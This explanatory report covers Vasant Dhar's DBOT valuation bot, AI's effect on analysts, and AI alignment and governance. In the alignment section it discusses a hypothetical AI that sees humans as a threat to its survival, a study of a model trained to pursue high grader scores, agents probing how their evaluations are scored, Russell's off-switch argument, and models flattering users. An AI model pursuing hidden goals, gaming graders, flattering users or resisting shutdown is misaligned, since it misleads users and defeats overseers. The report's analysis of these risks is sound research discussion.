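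Damodaran's valuation of Nvidia in June 2023 shows how such questions work. He began by asking whether AI was an incremental or a disruptive technology. Incremental technologies tend to create smaller markets with more predictable margins, while disruptive ones can create huge markets whose size is hard to estimate. He decided that AI was disruptive, then asked how earlier disruptions, such as personal computers and smartphones, had turned out for investors. The market as a whole had gained, but a few companies had done very well and many had failed. He turned to Nvidia only after answering these questions, and judged it likely to be one of the winners.

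Dhar compares this habit with that of "superforecasters", the political scientist Philip Tetlock's term for people with unusually good records of prediction. When asked about the chance of a recession next year, most people look at the latest employment figures. A superforecaster first asks how often recessions have happened over the past century, then adjusts that base rate for present conditions. Dhar and Sedoc hoped DBOT could learn to do the same. They admitted it could not yet produce comparable questions by itself, and Damodaran said his students struggled with them too.

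### Testing DBOT

Dhar and Sedoc emphasized DBOT's stability most. They had it value BYD several times in October and November 2024. The tone of its reports became more cautious as the US election approached and tariffs filled the news, but the valuation barely changed and stayed above the market price. This was an improvement on ChatGPT's reversals. They argued that this stability made it possible to backtest DBOT, meaning to test it on historical data.

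Stability covers only part of the error. Statisticians divide the average squared error of an estimate into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Variance is the scatter between repeated estimates, and bias is how far their average is from the truth. Running DBOT several times measures only variance. A wrong share count could produce the same wrong value in every run.

A model's answers can also be too stable. In *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, Klement (2026) describes an experiment by the MIT finance professor Andrew Lo and colleagues. They gave seven language models 64 scenarios for a stock, varying analysts' opinions, price trends, valuation and volatility. The more capable models varied their answers less from one scenario to the next. Less random noise is welcome, but advice should change when the facts change. A useful test of DBOT would therefore be to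 run it repeatedly on the same facts, then change one that should matter and check whether the estimate moves by a sensible amount.

The written report is not much of a safeguard either. Dhar and Sedoc present it as a transparent basis for DBOT's decisions, but they also pushed DBOT to write one bullish and one bearish report on BYD from the same numbers, and both were convincing. Kanokogi (2026) also points out, in *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?*, that models that score well on investment exams still tend to tell users what they want to hear. A persuasive report is therefore little help in deciding whether to buy. Lozovoy (2026), in *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process*, recommends traceable sources, clear rules and visible gaps. These would help more, since a reader who could trace the share count to its source could correct it.

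In a 2026 interview for MarketWatch, Dhar told the journalist Michael Sincere about a later DBOT result (Sincere, in *My Interview with AI Expert, Author, and Professor Vasant Dhar*). SpaceX's stock-market listing valued the company at $1.77 trillion, Damodaran valued it at about $1.2 trillion, and DBOT valued it at roughly $600 billion. Dhar attributed DBOT's lower figure to too much uncertainty in SpaceX's AI business, which needs heavy spending for an unclear return, and said that Damodaran took more of the company's numbers at face value.

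DBOT's estimate of SpaceX's value was half the size of Damodaran's. That is a large error if DBOT is meant to value companies as he would, but if the aim is accuracy, its estimate could be the better one, and only SpaceX's future performance can show which is closer. Different information may also explain part of the gap. Damodaran's slides, *Separating the wheat from the chaff in financial statements!*, describe a first valuation based on limited data, some of it unofficial, which he revisited once the prospectus came out.

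By Dhar's own standard, DBOT should be tested on many cases it has not seen, but nobody has yet published such a test. Damodaran writes in *The AI Bogeyman is coming* that Dhar told him in spring 2024 that he wanted to compare the bot's valuations with those of the best students in Damodaran's class. The 2025 paper reports no such comparison. It repeatedly describes DBOT as backtestable but contains no backtest of returns.

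A fair backtest would be difficult because, as Klement (2026) explains in *AI cannot pick stocks*, a language model's training text covers much of the past, so a test on those years indirectly gives it information about the future. Hiding later share prices from the spreadsheet would not remove what the model learned in training. A team at Tsinghua University addressed this by removing identifying details from data on Chinese stocks and controlling for each model's training period. From the start of 2024 to April 2026, a portfolio run by Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3%, against 36.9% for the market index, while one run by Kimi lost 24.2%. DBOT's language models can be swapped, and these results suggest that each replacement would need its own test.

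Running DBOT on every company in the S&P 500 would supply more cases, but they would not be independent, because one mistaken view of interest rates or tariffs would affect hundreds of valuations at once. Dhar sees a similar danger for markets, since investors who all trust the same AI will buy and sell together and make shocks larger. A reader's comment beneath Klement's article on the Lo study describes a more mixed result from that paper's simulated market. Adding language-model traders brought prices closer to fair value on average, but when all of them received the same false commentary, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its normal level.

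Dhar told Sincere that he would not let AI choose his investments unless he had tested the system and seen how much its answers changed under a different thesis. In August 2026 he still called fully automated long-term investing a long way off. He has become more interested in using DBOT to analyse scenarios. For example, an analyst might ask how new tariffs would affect every technology company in the S&P 500. Dhar estimates in *What Does it Mean to Be Human?* that this would take months or years by hand. On his map, this use has a lower cost per error than letting DBOT trade, provided that the analyst checks the results before anyone acts on them.

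### Fewer analysts, asking better questions

Dhar and Sedoc expect systems like DBOT to reduce the number of analysts. Junior analysts are the most at risk, because they do much of the collecting, calculating and drafting that DBOT now does in minutes, though Dhar and Sedoc allow that the bot might train some of them rather than replace them. Experienced analysts should become more productive, especially those who can supply the framing questions. For the foreseeable future, Dhar and Sedoc want a human expert to set those questions and DBOT to work through the consequences.

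Damodaran makes a similar distinction. He expects AI to take over valuations that follow fixed rules, such as those for accounting and legal purposes, before those that need judgment about a business. He also thinks analysts have made themselves easier to replace by turning valuation into mechanical financial modelling. When students want to begin by mastering Excel, he advises them to work on something else.

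People in the industry seem to agree about who is at risk from AI. In *Portfolio managers are safe from AI. Analysts are not*, Toulon reports a survey by a trade association for hedge funds and other alternative investment firms. About 74% of respondents thought generative AI was least likely to affect portfolio managers. Respondents ranked administrative staff among the most exposed, with analysts close behind. The survey collected opinions and did not count lost jobs.

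The advantage of asking good questions may not last. In *Are You Obsolete?*, a 2026 essay that QOSHE republished, Dhar writes that his latest trading strategy took a couple of years to develop. He says a few talented data scientists could now do the same work in days, if they knew what to ask and could interpret the intermediate results. He needed decades in markets to learn these skills, but he thinks it is "just a matter of time" before AI learns them too.

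Until then, firms will need people with that experience, and most have gained it through junior work. The trade association's report suggests that firms may have to find new ways for future portfolio managers to develop judgment. Damodaran developed his judgment over decades of valuing companies and tracking his mistakes. A junior who only reads DBOT's finished reports would get much less of that practice.

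## Alignment, regulation and everyday reliance on AI, 2020 to 2026

DBOT has a narrow goal, and it does its calculations in a spreadsheet that anyone can check. Dhar worries more about systems with broad goals and reasoning that nobody can read. In his 2023 history of AI, he wrote that such systems create an existential risk, a danger to humanity as a whole.

### Hidden goals

Dhar's argument begins with someone giving a powerful system a large goal, such as "save the planet". The system must break this into sub-goals. Nobody knows what they are, and one might be harmful. For example, the system might conclude that people are the greatest threat to "its survival" and that it should contain or eliminate them. Dhar calls this the alignment problem, and says it is impossible to determine whether a machine's hidden goals match ours.

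He does not make clear whose survival he means. If he means the planet's, the system has followed its instructions too literally, and a more carefully worded goal might help. If he means the system's own survival, careful wording helps much less, because a system has to keep running to achieve almost any goal.

Researchers can now test whether anyone can find out what a model's goals are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to do whatever it expected automated graders to score highly, whether or not users would want it. Four teams investigated the model without being told this goal, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could only exchange text with the model, which is all most customers can do.

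"Impossible" is therefore too strong, at least for a goal that researchers have planted. Showing that a model has no harmful goal is harder. Suppose one model in ten has such a goal, and audits catch three in four of these without false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, auditors would catch 75 and pass 925, including 25 harmful ones, so a model that passed would still have a 2.7% chance of being harmful. That risk may be acceptable for a system that drafts emails, but not for one that could endanger everyone.

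In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that a large group of misbehaving agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored, a far smaller aim than the one in Dhar's example.

Dhar gives no probability or date for a catastrophe in the 2023 article or in an interview he gave soon after his book came out to Gerry Baker of Free Expression, a Wall Street Journal opinion podcast. He called himself an optimist by nature in that interview, but he was talking about whether AI could make governments easier to understand. When Baker asked about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that machines might control or destroy us, Dhar contrasted it with the view of his NYU colleague Yann LeCun that nobody is designing these machines to be evil and people will work the problems out.

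Dhar was concerned about "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over one decision after another without noticing how much control they have lost. His example was hiring, where machines already screen CVs and increasingly conduct interviews.

This risk does not require a hidden goal, so an audit of the machine's goals would not detect it. Each handover could pass a sensible test of how often the machine errs and how much harm its errors do. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant has about six chances in a million of being rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same screening program and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 30%, even though no employer has become less accurate.

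### Conversations about control

Dhar has discussed these questions with guests on his podcast, Brave New World, since 2020. The NYU Center for Data Science says the podcast examines how machines are transforming humanity, including work, health, government and freedom. Amit Varma, the host of The Seen and the Unseen, said when it began that he was producing it for the Data Governance Network. Episodes cover many subjects besides AI risk, including smell, student debt and the filming of an octopus.

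In September 2021 Dhar spoke to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, about how people could stop a more intelligent entity from taking control (Brave New World, 2021). Russell had proposed an answer in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which Dhar cites in his history. Russell thinks engineers should stop building machines that pursue a fixed goal and instead build ones that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do.

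Uncertainty could make a machine easier to switch off. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth -10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the machine waits and the owner correctly stops every bad plan, the average rises to 6, so the machine does better by letting the owner decide. A machine that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by waiting.

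The result depends on the owner's judgment. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. Once *e* exceeds 40%, waiting is worth less than acting immediately. Russell's proposal is therefore weakest where people are poor judges of what a machine is planning, and Dhar fears such cases because the machine may have sub-goals that people cannot read.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, discussed a more immediate danger in November 2024. She argued for caution with driverless cars, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Brave New World*. The episode's suggested reading includes an article on California's ban on robotaxis from Cruise, a General Motors company, after a serious accident in San Francisco in 2023. Another vehicle had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her,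 stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is usually the safe thing to do after a collision, but it was dangerous in this situation, so the car did harm without any malice or grand plan.

LeCun was also an early guest on Brave New World. The topics listed for his episode, *The Nature of Intelligence*, are perception, common sense, research in industry and universities, and consciousness, but not AI risk. This report's account of his reassuring view of AI risk comes from Dhar's summary of it to Baker.

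### Social media as a warning

Dhar doesn't want to leave AI to the companies that run it, because he thinks history shows that they often fail to do the right thing. His main example is social media. He told Baker that his colleague Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, had described how it harmed children, and that AI companions could do the same "on steroids".

Dhar generally favours making companies pay for the harm they cause rather than banning products in advance. For social media, this would require evidence that a platform had caused a particular harm. That is difficult for political polarisation, as another of his guests, the NYU political scientist Joshua Tucker, has argued. Tucker told Dhar in April 2024 that social media might deserve less blame for polarisation than it usually gets, according to My Podcast Data.

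One of the studies listed with that episode is *Less Than You Think*, by Andrew Guess, Jonathan Nagler and Tucker. They examined what a sample of Americans had shared on Facebook around the 2016 election and found that more than nine in ten had shared no links to fake-news sites. This counts against the idea that most users were spreading false news, though a few busy users can still reach a large audience. The finding is better evidence about misinformation than about polarisation.

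Kevin Aslett and colleagues found that searching online to check a false story can make people more likely to believe it. Telling users to check for themselves may therefore be a poor substitute for regulation.

Neither study contradicts Haidt's claims about children. A regulator who followed Dhar's approach would have to consider the two kinds of harm separately, and might hold a platform liable for one but not the other.

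### Restrictions, obligations and rights

The last chapter of *Thinking With Machines* is called "Governance: Will We Govern AI or Will AI Govern Us?". The publisher says the book poses questions and avoids easy answers, and Dhar left several of the main questions open in his interview with Baker.

| Issue | What Dhar supports | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | Probably banning a robot from arresting people at home for unpaid taxes | Which other uses a free society should rule out |
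| Obligations | Liability when AI causes harm | Whether a chatbot should have a duty of care, as a doctor or therapist does |
| Rights | No firm proposal | Whether AI may sign contracts or hire and fire a board, and whether people may always turn it off |
| Oversight | Not relying on AI companies to do the right thing | Whether existing agencies are enough, and whether machines should help staff them |

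All five people quoted praising Dhar's book on the bookseller Akademika's page, including Damodaran, have been guests on his podcast. Their endorsements are impressive but are not independent reviews.

In 2023 Dhar wrote that existing laws were not designed for problems such as deepfakes and copied work, and that legislators would need to expand them. He asked when responsibility should fall on the company that trains a model, the company that builds a product with it, or the user.

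Existing law can deal with some of these cases. Dhar mentioned a boy who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot. The boy was Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of his mother's lawsuit against the chatbot's maker to proceed, including claims under product-liability law. The ruling showed that a court could consider, without a new law on AI, whether the company was to blame, though the judge did not decide that question.

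When an AI investment manager loses money, it can be hard to tell whether the firm using it is at fault. In the United States, a registered investment adviser has a legal duty to act in its clients' interests, whether it uses people or software, so clients have a firm to sue. But a loss alone does not show that the firm did anything wrong, since even a good trading program can lose on nearly half its trades. A court would have to examine the firm's conduct, such as whether it had tested the program on new data and kept to the risks the client had accepted.

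The law is less useful when no person is in charge. Dhar imagines an AI that runs a business so well that its owner forgets about it. The owner dies, and the AI keeps running the business. Dhar asks whether the AI could then sign contracts or replace the board, and suggests the corporation as a possible model, since a corporation has legal rights without being a person.

The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that the AI business lacks what a corporation has: human directors whom a court can question and punish, and assets that a court can seize. If legislators let an AI control property as a company does, they could require it to have a named human guardian who answers for its actions and enough insurance to cover the damage it might do.

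Dhar's reliance on liability also conflicts with his concern about existential risk. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is developing a system with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $10 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on eliminating the risk, even though this would prevent $1 billion in expected damage. If the damage were human extinction, no one could enforce the company's liability at all.

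Dhar told Baker that regulating in advance can hamper innovation. This objection is reasonable for products whose makers can pay for the harm they cause. It is much weaker for the systems in his 2023 argument, where a safety test or audit is useful only before the harm occurs. He already accepts advance bans to protect a free society, so he could make another exception for catastrophic risks without giving up liability for everything else.

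### A doctor, a board member and a companion

In August 2026, Dhar said yes to an AI family doctor and an AI board member, but no to AI companions, because they cannot feel.

The doctor is a surprising choice because in 2016 Dhar had put diabetes prediction on the human side of his Decision Automation Map, and after his book came out he told Baker that he was still reluctant to trust an algorithm with his health. He said that machines might reach 75% to 80% accuracy in healthcare, and that he was unwilling to accept a missed cancer as a consequence.

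In the same interview, however, he gave a reason to expect AI to replace some of doctors' work. He had high levels of PSA, a protein that doctors measure to look for prostate problems, and two experienced urologists could not explain them. He thought a doctor should be able to tell him what had happened to, say, 13,970 earlier patients whose PSA had changed in the same way over time. Doctors are too busy to keep such records, but a machine could assemble them.

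With that many cases, the margin of error for the share of patients with a given outcome would be less than one percentage point. As with the diabetes rule, the records would still not show which treatment to choose. But Dhar is now comparing the machine with the doctors available to him. The 2016 map did not include this comparison, which can favour an AI doctor even though errors are as harmful as ever.

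A board member's errors can be expensive too, but a board decides together, so the other members can question or outvote an AI before its mistake does any damage. An AI is therefore safer as a board member than as chief executive, provided that the human members don't simply defer to it.

Dhar objects to AI companions because they feel nothing, however good their advice is. This adds a third criterion, whether the role requires someone who can feel, to the frequency and severity of errors. If the role does require it, better technology of the same kind will not change his answer.

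Dhar's objection about children does fit the framework. He told Baker that those between about 10 and 16 may believe a chatbot cares about them, which is an error by the user and can be harmful. But this argument supports age limits and clear warnings more than rejecting companions for adults who know what they are talking to. Feeling may also matter in medicine, since a family doctor who delivers bad news does part of a companion's job, and Dhar accepts that patients may still want a human touch.

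Dhar has also pointed out that human feedback builds cultural bias into AI. Companies employ many people to judge a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Suppose 60 of 100 raters think a doctor should give a patient a grim prognosis directly, and 40 think the family should hear it first. A model trained to win the most approval could choose the direct approach every time and never reflect the view of the other 40. A model's error rate on such a question depends on whose judgment counts as correct.

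### Who does the thinking

Dhar warned Baker of an "impending bifurcation of humanity". He expects some people to ask AI good questions, judge its answers and use it to learn about neighbouring fields. He expects others to ask only for the answer, and their thinking to decline from lack of exercise. He tells his students to use ChatGPT to improve their assignments but not to do the work for them.

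Dhar's evidence is what he has seen as a teacher, so it can't separate the effect of AI from differences between students. Those who use AI well may have been better students to begin with.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and the rest without AI. Compared with the students who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot earned grades 48% higher on the practice problems, and those with the hint version earned grades 127% higher. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hint version did about as well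 as that group.

This supports Dhar's distinction between using AI to learn and using it to get answers, at least for one subject over a short period. It doesn't show a lasting decline in anyone's ability to think. AI also didn't improve the exam results of students who used it well, though Dhar's prediction about people on that side of the divide suggests it would.

Dhar puts much of the responsibility for which side people end up on with the users themselves. In the experiment, however, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots to classes, and the chatbot's design made the difference. Self-discipline may not be enough, because the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.
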